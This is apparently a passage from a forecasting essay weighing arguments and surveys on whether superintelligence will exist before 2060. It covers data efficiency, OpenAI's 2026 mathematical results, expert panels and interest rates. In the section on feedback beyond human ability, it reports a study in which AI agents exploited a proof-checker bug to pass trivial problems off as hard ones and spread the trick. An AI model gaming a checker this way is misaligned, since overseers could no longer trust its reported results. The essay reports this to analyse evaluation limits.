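The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, because a person starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. AI systems can also share experience. A million copies of one system, working continuously, would collect 60,000 years of experience in 22 days. This would help only if the system could learn from its own work, which today's systems don't do because they are frozen after training. It also wouldn't help with situations that arise too rarely to learn from.

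If sharing experience isn't enough, researchers will have to make AI learn more from each example. At illustrative rates, closing a 2,500-fold gap would take about seven years if data efficiency tripled every year, 19 years if it grew 1.5-fold a year, and 35 years if it grew 1.25-fold a year. The threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is a gain in how efficiently algorithms use compute, and data efficiency may improve more slowly. Bouchard's argument can therefore support a delay past 2060 only if data efficiency improves slowly and nobody finds a way around the problem.

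### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the DeepMind report, suggests that AI trained mainly on human writing may be confined to human concepts. People arrived at concepts such as force by observing the world, deciding what to measure and testing their ideas, whereas an AI system receives the finished concept. On this view, AI improves rapidly on benchmarks because it is mastering what people already know how to define and check, and its progress could slow sharply once it has caught up.

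Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern AI on as much text as today's systems use, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. The system seems very unlikely to work out general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

Hardly any person would pass that test either. Many people, working with instruments, took more than two centuries to get from pre-Newtonian science to relativity. A fairer test would give laboratories and plenty of time to a large group of AI systems. Genewein and colleagues add that even if no single system could form new concepts, millions of systems working together might outperform large human organisations. Under a strict definition, though, a superintelligence has to be better than people at inventing concepts, among other cognitive tasks.

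If the barrier exists, AI would have to form concepts from its own observations and check them against reality, so the speed of experiments would limit its progress. Chemical reactions and living organisms take time, and nobody can simulate complex organisms precisely enough to replace experiments on them. This could delay progress in biology by decades. The barrier should be easiest to cross in mathematics, where researchers can test a new concept without a laboratory. If AI could only recombine familiar ideas even there, that would be strong evidence for the barrier, while forming new mathematical concepts would be weaker evidence against it.

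### The mathematical results of 2026

In November 2025, Bouchard wrote that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field. By May 2026, an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The number theorist Arul Shankar said in OpenAI's announcement, quoted by Physics World, that the proof showed AI models could have "original ingenious ideas". *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten more results that OpenAI published that summer. In September, OpenAI published a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion.

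On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, produced by an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the groups and solutions to special cases for another 27%. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

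Many of the results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had formalised 300 main results across 719 manuscripts, or 42%. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) puts the count by problem at 127 of 372, or 34%. Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues found that nobody had confirmed that the statements match across the collection by 10 October.

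OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated one paper and affected two others. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that the company revised 14 more. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain possibly serious errors.

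Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* covers the Navier–Stokes proof and three further claims that OpenAI made on 26 October. The best-known results have reached very different stages of verification:

| Claimed result | Verification |
|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes problem | A Lean proof exists, but it differs from the one in the paper; the team that found the mismatch thinks the Lean version is probably a valid solution |
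| No zeros of the Riemann zeta function with real part above 7/8 | Lean proof with a nine-line statement; someone outside OpenAI repeated the check |
| No algorithm can decide whether every polynomial equation has a solution in fractions | Depends on two other new results that nobody has confirmed |
| Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | OpenAI has released the model's output for experts to study |
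| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists review it |

The evidence against Bouchard's claim holds even without the weakest results. If half of the October solutions without Lean proofs turned out to be wrong, about 250 would remain. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, which a system might find by searching through many candidates, and most of the others are general proofs. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that one of the October proofs would have earned a human author "an instant Fields Medal" (*‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, a New York Times article republished in The Straits Times, 2026).

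The evidence against Lerchner's barrier is weaker. The zeta paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, said that Astra wasn't building new branches of mathematics, although the October results came from a different model. The mathematician Terence Tao argues in *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* (The Indian Express) that solving problems is only a means to the wider aims of mathematics.

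There are also disputes about where some of the ideas came from. Two mathematicians working on Navier–Stokes accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which the company denied. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports complaints about academic rigour in the earlier ten results. Several mathematicians suspect that the model came up with some of the October questions, because they were very specific or went against expert opinion. If it did, that would be better evidence of originality than another proof, but Infobae reports that OpenAI did not respond when asked.

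The model's failures might be even more informative. It attempted over 3,600 problems that are not among the published results, and OpenAI has not said which ones. The barrier would look real if those problems mostly needed new concepts, but more like an ordinary limit on ability if they were just longer or harder. For now, the results rule out the claim that AI can only repeat what it has read, but they don't show whether it could invent something like the concept of force from observations.

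### Feedback on work beyond human ability

Training improves a system only if its better attempts can be distinguished from its worse ones. Once AI surpasses the best people, they may no longer be able to judge its attempts, so training might reward work that only looks good. Genewein and colleagues think that progress could then stall or go backwards, and that nobody has yet found a practical test of general superhuman intelligence.

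Automatic scoring can also be cheated. In a 2026 study that Genewein and colleagues describe, AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents then used the trick on problems they had failed to solve. Some agents objected and staged a boycott, which suggests that AI might help detect such cheating, but they had no power to stop it.

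The evaluation problem doesn't prevent AI from becoming superhuman wherever success is easy to measure. DeepMind's AlphaZero surpassed every human chess player by playing against itself, which worked because the rules determine who has won. Engineers don't need to understand how AI designed a new battery to see that it lasts longer. With such tasks, the evaluation problem might delay progress by a few years while researchers build better tests.

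Progress could stall for decades on tasks whose results take that long to appear. A system that proposes school reforms and learns from their effects 15 years later would get only two full rounds of feedback before 2060. Trying many reforms at once would give it more examples in each round but wouldn't make the rounds shorter. But people also lack feedback on these tasks, so the best human performance may be easier to beat than in chess. The larger difficulty is that judges might be unable to confirm that a system had beaten it.

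### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing methods, building useful products and getting organisations to adopt them. Adoption can take decades because companies have to reorganise their work and, in areas such as medicine, show that a product is safe.

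Most of this concerns how people use AI after someone has built it. But slow adoption could also delay the invention itself, because AI companies would earn less and have less to spend on compute.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence is a coherent thing to forecast. They don't think intelligence is a single scale on which a machine could stand far above people. They prefer to ask how much power someone has to change the world, and people have always used tools to increase that power. The fair comparison would then be between AI working alone and people who use AI, and AI alone might never surpass them.

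The DeepMind definition avoids this by comparing the machine with tens of thousands of experts limited to the tools of 2010. It doesn't need a single scale either, since judges could compare results one field at a time. A machine could meet this definition while people with AI tools still controlled everything important, so superintelligence could exist even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about society.

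Their claim that many tasks have a low ceiling is more directly about capability. They expect AI to do no better than trained people at forecasting political events, for example, because much of the outcome may depend on chance. If many tasks were like this, superintelligence might be impossible under a strict definition. But judges could reasonably exclude tasks at which nothing can do much better than people. Mathematics also seems to have no ceiling near the human level.

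They also worry that AI researchers concentrate on popular ideas. If current methods are a dead end, researchers might take a long time to abandon them, especially after spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres designed for those methods. This could plausibly turn a delay of years into one of decades.

### Ten steps multiplied together

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) give one of the lowest published estimates, which doesn't depend on any single obstacle. By transformative AGI they mean AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and that people have deployed at scale. They expect AGI eventually, and Sanders worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper. They listed ten things that would have to happen by 2043 and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

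The last column of the table extends their estimates to 2060. It assumes that steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 each have a constant yearly chance of being achieved from 2023 onwards. For step 3, it assumes that hardware efficiency improves another 100-fold after 2043. The chances of avoiding derailment stay the same, because a longer period allows more wars and bans but also more time to recover.

| Step | By 2043 | By 2060 |
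|---|---|---|
| 1. Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 82% |
| 2. AI can learn faster than people | 40% | 61% |
| 3. Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 37% |
| 4. Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | 82% |
| 5. Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 68% |
| 6. Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 70% |
| 7. AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 90% |
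| 8. Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 70% |
| 9. Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 90% |
| 10. Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 4% |

The usual objection is that the steps are correlated. Suppose AGI needs five technical steps and each has a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all five is 3%. But suppose half of possible worlds are "easy", with a 90% chance for each step, and half are "hard", with a 10% chance. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all five is now 30%, because success at one step makes it more likely that we are in an easy world.

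Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they allowed for this by making every estimate conditional on the earlier steps. Their estimate for chips and power would have been much lower if they hadn't assumed that AGI was on the way. The reply is mathematically sound, because multiplying conditional probabilities gives the right answer even if the steps are correlated. But they may not have raised the later estimates enough. In the example with easy and hard worlds, the correct conditional chances rise from 50% to 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%. Their five technical estimates are 60%, 40%, 16%, 60% and 46%, which would make sense only if the steps are hard for largely separate reasons.

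They also include five ways progress could be derailed but no sudden breakthrough that could put it back on track. Even a 5% chance of such a breakthrough bringing transformative AGI by 2043 would raise the total to about 5%, more than ten times their figure. They kept the steps general to avoid ruling out alternative routes, but a list of requirements can easily miss a route nobody has thought of.

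### Which of the ten steps still matter

The step with the lowest estimate has probably changed the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, and gave an 80% chance that AGI's requirement would be within four orders of magnitude of that. They put the computers of 2023 about five orders of magnitude behind the brain in cost efficiency and expected them to gain at most two within 15 years. For this step to succeed, AGI could therefore need no more than a thousandth of the brain's computation. A bell curve with the same spread puts the chance of that at 17%, close to their 16%. Replacing their brain estimate with the 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in Cotra's report raises the chance to about 79%.

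The mathematical results suggest that the lower requirement is closer, at least for some work. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total cost per published result was about $1,100 to $11,000. At $25 an hour, $11,000 pays for 11 weeks of a person's time, and specialists had failed to solve many of these problems for far longer. So AI has already beaten the $25 threshold at one kind of expert work, though not at nearly all valuable tasks.

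The first step also looks more likely than it did in 2023, because AI systems now do some of the research work that seemed to require new algorithms. The fifth step looks more likely too, because data centres are being built rapidly. The likelihood of the second step has changed less. Reinforcement learning gives AI enormous amounts of practice on tasks with checkable answers, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were thinking of skills that people learn over years from slow feedback.

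Several of the ten steps aren't necessary for superintelligence at all. A superintelligence doesn't need robots or mass production, and it could cost far more than $25 an hour. The condition of continued effort already covers most of the derailments. Removing these requirements one after another from the 2060 column changes the result dramatically:

| Requirements kept | Chance they are met before 2060 |
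|---|---|
| All ten | 4% |
| No derailments | 10% |
| No robots or mass production either | 19% |
| Running costs of up to $25,000 an hour allowed | 37% |
| Only the algorithms and fast learning | 50% |

So even the pessimistic 2023 estimates leave only a 50% to 63% chance of no AGI before 2060, if AGI can be expensive and needs no robots. If progress since then justified raising the probabilities of the two remaining steps to 90% and 80%, the chance of no AGI would be 28%, though superintelligence would still require a further step. The remaining argument rests mostly on the second of the two steps, which is the same worry about slow learning that Bouchard raises.

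### How long a limit would have to last

The general reply to these arguments is that AI has overcome many supposed limits within a few years. Bouchard's claim about new ideas held up for about six months. Reinforcement learning eased the shortage of text, and the best score on ARC-AGI-3, which tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles, rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in half a year.

But these were limits that someone could state precisely and test, which also made them good targets for developers. The limits that last may be harder to define, such as poor judgement about which research is worth doing. A single one of them would be enough to prevent superintelligence, since the system has to be better than people at virtually everything. The next table shows the chance that a limit survives from 2027 to the end of 2059, and the chance that at least one of five independent limits does:

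| Yearly chance of overcoming each limit | One limit survives | At least one of five survives |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 3% | 15% |
| 5% | 18% | 64% |

If the limits have a common cause, the danger is smaller than the last column shows. A system that learned from its own experience as efficiently as people do might become more reliable, need less data and form its own concepts. Anyone who criticizes Allyn-Feuer and Sanders for ignoring correlation should account for it here too.

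Long stalls happen even while people keep working. Researchers popularised backpropagation, the method that still trains neural networks, in 1986, but such a network didn't decisively win a major image-recognition contest until 2012, largely because computers and datasets had been too small. A missing idea might take longer to find, since in that case the method already existed. 80,000 Hours suggests a rate of one fundamental advance per decade, at which we should expect about three in 33 years. If each has a 50% chance of supplying the missing idea, there is a 19% chance that it will still be missing in 2060. If each has a 25% chance, that rises to 44%. A forecaster who gave a 30% chance that AGI needs such an advance would then have a 6% to 13% chance of no AGI before 2060 from this cause alone.

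The human brain is another reason to expect people to overcome the limits on reaching human level. It learns from little data and forms new concepts using about as much power as a light bulb, so none of this is physically impossible. Researchers have 33 years to find one of possibly many ways to do it, with much more money than before and increasing help from AI. The argument is weaker for superintelligence, because nothing in nature is far better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task. A stall that began just above human level could therefore last longer than one that began below it.

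## What surveys, panels and forecasters imply for 2060

Published forecasts usually combine the date of AGI, the time from AGI to superintelligence and the chance of a long stall into one judgement, which is usually reported as a single median year. Readers who want the chance that superintelligence will still be missing in 2060 have to work it out themselves, often by assuming a shape for the forecast's probability distribution.

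### From a median to a tail

In 2026, members of Sentinel, a group of forecasters that tracks global risks, estimated when an AI system "much better than the best human at every cognitive task" would exist, assuming no catastrophe and no government or self-imposed slowdown. Their five medians were 2030, 2030, 2031 (initially mistyped as 2039), 2038 and 2050. The earliest 10th percentile was October 2027 and the latest 90th percentile was "never", so at least one forecaster gave at least a 10% chance that superintelligence will never exist.

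Turning these medians into tails requires an assumption about what each forecaster expects if the median date passes. One possibility is a constant yearly chance of success. If the median is m years away, the chance of no success within t years is then 0.5^(t/m). Another is that each year of failure makes the problem look harder, as under Laplace's rule, in which case the chance is 1/(1 + t/m). With 34 years to go, the two curves give very different tails for the forecasters with early medians:

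| Forecaster's median | Constant yearly chance | Falling yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 (two forecasters) | 0.3% | 11% |
| 2031 | 1% | 13% |
| 2038 | 14% | 26% |
| 2050 | 37% | 41% |
| Average of the five | 11% | 20% |

If the yearly chance of building superintelligence is constant, the headline median of 2031 implies a 1% chance that it will still be missing in 2060. Averaging the five forecasts gives 11%, nearly all of it from the two forecasters with the latest medians. The average is the better summary here because any of the five might be right, and the median ignores how far those two are from the others.

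The average depends on a loose definition. A reader suggested that Sentinel adopt the AI Futures Project's numerical threshold, and Sentinel replied that it saw little sense in worrying much about exact wording in a periodical. The reader answered that their median could be a few years or a few centuries away, or anything in between, depending on the definition.

The median forecast on the forecasting website Metaculus is also early. In July 2026, its roughly 1,900 forecasters expected the first general AI system in October 2032. To qualify, a system must pass a long conversational test and assemble a model car, among other things. These criteria fall short of superintelligence, but they include a physical task. The same two curves give a 2% to 16% chance that such a system will still not exist in 2060.

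The AI Futures Project's dates are earlier still. If progress runs at 75% of the pace in its *AI 2027* scenario, the group's current working figure, superintelligence would arrive around the end of 2028. But forecasts by two of its members leave a 6% to 15% chance of no automated coder before 2060, which implies at least as high a chance of no superintelligence by then.

### What AI researchers expect

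Academic researchers give much later dates. AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. Its main question is about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume that science continues without major disruption, which is close to the condition of continued effort.

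*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a 50% date of 2060 from the 2022 survey and 2047 from the 2023 survey. An early summary, *2022 ai expert survey results* (2022), gave 2059 for the 2022 survey. AI Impacts conducted a fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives that survey's 50% date as 2042.

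*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives more of the 2023 distribution, with a 20% chance of HLMI by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. A straight line between the last two points gives 56% by 2060, which leaves about a 44% chance of no HLMI by then. Only the median is available for the 2024 survey. If the rest of the distribution shrank in proportion, the chance of no HLMI by 2060 fell only from about 50% in the 2022 survey to about 39% in the 2024 survey, although the median moved 18 years earlier.

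HLMI isn't superintelligence, but the surveys also asked what would follow it. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans across all professions within two years of HLMI, and 60% within 30 years. Combining these answers with the HLMI dates gives an estimate for 2060:

| When HLMI arrives | Chance | Typical time left before 2060 | Chance of vastly better AI in that time | Contribution |
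|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2031 | 20% | 30 years or more | 60% | 12% |
| 2031 to 2047 | 30% | 21 years | 44% | 13% |
| 2047 to 2060 | 6% | 6.5 years | 18% | 1% |
| Total | 56% | | | 26% |

The researchers' answers imply about a 74% chance that superintelligence will not be built before 2060. If they had all expected it two years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the implied chance would be 45%. The longer gap they expect accounts for the difference of almost 30 percentage points.

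Experts already expected a long gap between human-level AI and superintelligence before the current AI boom. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) describe their 2012–2013 survey, in which experts put a 50% chance on human-level AI around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after that. In 2016, AI Impacts' respondents gave a 50% chance of vastly better AI within 30 years of HLMI, and in 2022 and 2023 they gave 60%. Estimates of the gap have barely changed, although the expected date of HLMI has changed a great deal.

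It is hard to know how seriously to take those answers about the gap. The median respondent also thought there was about an even chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. In Grace and colleagues' wording, that argument is that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. A respondent with that view should probably give vastly better AI more than a 10% chance of arriving within two years, or at least expect it well before year 30. Also, "all professions" includes manual work, which could take longer to automate and isn't required for superintelligence. Both points suggest that 74% is too high as an estimate for superintelligence, though neither is enough to work out by how much.

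### The LEAP panel

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

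Panelists then gave dates on the assumption that this happens. The median expert put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier, 50% on 2050 and 75% on 2065. The year 2060 is two-thirds of the way from 2050 to 2065, so a straight line gives

50% + (10/15 × 25%) ≈ 67%

That 67% applies only if agreement comes before 2100. Multiplying it by the 80% chance of that gives about a 53% chance of AGI by 2060, and so about a 47% chance of no AGI by then. A curved interpolation changes the result by about two percentage points.

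The panel's overall median is about 2057, when the conditional probability reaches the 62.5% needed for an overall probability of 50%. The often-quoted date of 2050 is therefore about seven years too early as an overall median.

The superforecasters on the panel also said 80%, with a median date of 2047. If their uncertainty has the same shape as the experts', their forecast implies about a 43% chance of no AGI before 2060.

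Multiplying the two medians is only approximate, because they may come from different people. Suppose a panel has three members:

| Panelist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance it comes by 2060, if so | Chance of AGI by 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| B | 95% | 67% | 64% |
| C | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| Median | 80% | 67% | 36% |

The product of the first two medians is 54%, but the median panelist puts the chance at 36%. If A's second answer were 95% and C's were 30%, the first two medians would stay the same, but the median chance of AGI by 2060 would be 64%. To get the right answer, an analyst has to multiply each person's two answers before taking the median. The 47% could easily be off by ten points in either direction.

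The figure is also for AGI. If superintelligence arrived exactly two years after AGI, the chance of not having it by 2060 would rise to 49%. If it arrived ten years after, the chance would rise to 60%.

### The forecasts compared

The last column below is the estimated chance that each row's event will not happen before 2060. Most rows are about human-level AI, and only Sentinel's is about superintelligence.

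| Source | Date | Sample | Event | Conditions | Median | Implied tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | AI experts | Human-level AI | No major disruption | 2040–2050 | about 30% |
| Grace and colleagues | 2022 | 738 researchers | HLMI | No major disruption | 2060 | about 50% |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 1,714 researchers | HLMI | No major disruption | 2047 | about 44% |
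| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 774 researchers | All occupations automatable | None stated | 2116 | about 75% |
| Portfolio | December 2024 | 1,580 researchers | HLMI | No major disruption | 2042 | about 39% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | Panel majority agrees AGI exists | None stated | about 2057 | about 47% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | Panel majority agrees AGI exists | None stated | about 2054 | about 43% |
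| Metaculus | July 2026 | about 1,900 forecasters | General AI, including robotics | None stated | 2032 | 2% to 16% |
| AI Futures Project | 2025–26 | Two forecasters | Automated coder | Varied | early 2030s or sooner | 6% to 15% |
| Sentinel | 2026 | Five forecasters | Superintelligence | No slowdown or catastrophe | 2031 | 11% to 20% |

LEAP and Sentinel differ partly because LEAP's 47% includes worlds in which a ban or a war stops AI development, which Sentinel excluded. If a forecaster gave such an interruption a 15% chance and expected no AGI by 2060 in 70% of those worlds, an overall 47% would imply about 43% if AI development continued. That adjustment accounts for only a small part of the difference between the two forecasts.

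Another survey doesn't fit the table because it reports the share of respondents who gave each answer. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. Asked about systems that considerably surpass the best human experts across many intellectual fields, 12.7% put them more than 25 years away and 5.9% said they already exist. The 12.7% is not a probability, because someone who expects superintelligence in ten years may still give a 30% chance that it takes until 2060, and the poll would record only the ten-year answer.

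In the same poll, 52.4% of the researchers said AGI needs a fundamental discovery. A crude approach is to treat that share as the probability that they are right. Multiplying it by the earlier estimate of a 19% to 44% chance that a missing idea will still be missing in 2060 gives a 10% to 23% chance of no AGI by then for that reason alone.

### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts asked half of its respondents when HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and asked the others how likely it was to exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023, the first group's median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years, but the second group's median estimate of the chance within 20 years was only 30%.

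The form of the question changes the chance of no HLMI by 2060 that we get by projecting the median answers. The group asked to name years gave medians of 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI and 50 years for a 90% chance, which implies about a 27% chance of no HLMI by 2060. The group asked for probabilities gave medians of 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40, which implies about 53%. Researchers were assigned to the groups at random, so the difference comes from the form of the question. A tail of 44% is therefore partly an average of answers to the two forms.

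Grace and colleagues found a larger gap between forecasts for HLMI, which concerns tasks, and forecasts for the automation of all occupations. It was more than 60 years in each of the first three surveys and 56 years in the fourth. They don't know why. The occupation questions left out the instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted, and respondents first had to think about particular jobs such as surgeon and truck driver. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether respondents expect people to build such AI and then "effectively sit on that for several generations". He suspects they chose not to think about it very hard.

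Adamczewski combines the HLMI and occupation questions into one estimate, which gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This implies about a 66% chance that it will not be feasible by 2060. Combining the questions prevents readers from picking whichever they prefer, and he finds that the HLMI dates have been reported far more widely than the occupation dates. But the HLMI question is probably the closer match for superintelligence, because thinking about occupations such as surgeon and truck driver draws attention to physical work.

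His reanalysis also shows how little the researchers agree. The middle half of them gave probabilities between 1% and 60% for full automation by 2048. For occupations, one large group gave probabilities near 0% for 2080 and 2100 and another gave probabilities near 100%, so few researchers hold a view close to the median.

### Who answers, and what they gain from being right

The 2024 survey went to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%. People who find the question interesting may be more likely to reply, and Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field. In 2023, AI Impacts found that most groups it could identify had responded at similar rates. This eases concerns about bias by age or place of work, but people within those groups could still have replied at different rates depending on their beliefs.

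Portfolio reports a bias in the other direction. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts collects addresses for its surveys. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that the academics among them were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies.

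Company researchers see unreleased systems, which is a reason to trust them more about the next year or two. But they also chose to work at companies that are trying to build AGI, and many will profit if investors believe it is near. Their inside knowledge will be more than 30 years old by 2060, so it should count for much less in a forecast for that year than in one for 2028.

LEAP's question is unusually hard because panelists have to predict when most of their own group will agree that AGI exists. A system could pass the test in 2057 and the majority might recognise it only in 2062. If agreement takes three years, agreement by 2063 means AGI existed before 2060, and the chance of no AGI before 2060 falls from 47% to 43%. A superintelligence that a company kept to itself, or that cost 50 times as much as a person, would not count. The institute's footnote describes the milestone as beating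 top human performance on most non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile, so panelists may not all have had the same event in mind.

Nobody can reward a forecaster for accuracy about 2060 until 2060. A prediction market could pay people before then for correcting its price, but markets that take decades to resolve attract little money. At an interest rate of 4%, a contract that is certain to pay $1 in 33 years is worth only 27 cents today. A trader who knew that the true chance was 90% and could buy the contract for 20 cents would expect a profit of about five cents in today's value. Superintelligence might also make the winnings worthless by making everyone rich or killing everyone.

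### What interest rates suggest

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish looked for evidence in real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. If people expect AI to make them far richer or kill them soon, they have less reason to save now, so borrowers would have to offer higher real rates. When the economists first made this argument in early 2023, long-term real rates in the United States were below 2%. They concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within the next few decades.

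A standard equation gives the size of the effect:

r = ρ + γg + x

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer the present to the future, g is the growth of consumption per person, and x is the yearly chance of death from a catastrophe. The number γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of catastrophe, the rate is 3%. If growth rose to 30%, the rate would be 31%.

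That looks like a very sensitive test, but investors who are unsure whether the growth will come should demand much less. Suppose they think growth may jump to 30% in 2040 and otherwise stay at 2%. The price of a 30-year bond is then an average over the two worlds, and the bond is worth very little in the world where everyone becomes rich. The price therefore depends mostly on the ordinary world:

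| Investors' chance of the growth jump | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.4% |

Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors as a group aren't close to certain of explosive growth by 2040. But it is hard to tell from rates whether investors put the chance at 5% or 20%, because government borrowing, ageing populations and central banks can all move rates by half a percentage point.

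Critics doubt that bond prices reflect careful thought about AI. A few investors who expect superintelligence can't move a market of many trillions of dollars, and they could lose money for years while waiting for others to agree. Workers who fear that AI will replace them may save more, which pushes rates down. The benefits might also go to a small group, or arrive long after the technology. The last objection matters most for 2060, because the argument from interest rates concerns growth and catastrophe, and a superintelligence could exist for years before it caused either. Low interest rates might justify a slightly higher probability that superintelligence will still be missing in 2060 than forecasters with early medians allow, but not a probability of 70%.

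### What the recent revisions show

AI Impacts' date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060, 2047 and 2042 in later ones. Extending that sequence would be a mistake, because a forecaster who knows that next year's evidence will lower the chance of a long delay should lower it today. If the forecaster puts that chance at 40% and thinks the evidence is equally likely to move it to 30% or 50%, the average is still 40%, so no change is needed now. A long run of changes in one direction suggests that people were slow to react, which justifies one correction now, but we can't tell from the run how large it should be.

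The other questions in the same surveys moved less consistently. The date for automating all occupations went from 2136 to 2164, then fell to 2116 and then 2098. Of 18 narrower milestones that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, researchers later moved 15 further into the future and three closer. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date came forward by 13 years, but the dates for 32 particular tasks came forward by an average of one year, so changed views on specific tasks don't fully explain the larger shift. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and it may have changed researchers' general sense of what is possible more than their view of any single task.

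LEAP's panelists also revised their forecasts in both directions. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. The average rose by 0.20 levels among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. But 74% of the people who answered both times stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level.

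Some of the panel's near-term expectations already look slow. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an even chance that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Reaching eight hours would take about 1.4 doublings from the level METR measured in May, or four to nine months at the rates METR has recorded. The panel answered before OpenAI published its mathematical results and METR reported on the acceleration at Anthropic. Sarma and colleagues report that in LEAP's 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave no more than about a 30% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. If OpenAI's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem stands, AI will have solved one about a year after that survey.

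This is a reason to think that a LEAP survey today would give earlier dates, and that 47% is probably too high. How much lower it should be depends on why the panelists gave late dates. Panelists who expected slow, steady progress should revise a lot, but nothing so far contradicts those who expected fast progress on checkable tasks followed by a long search for something that current methods lack.

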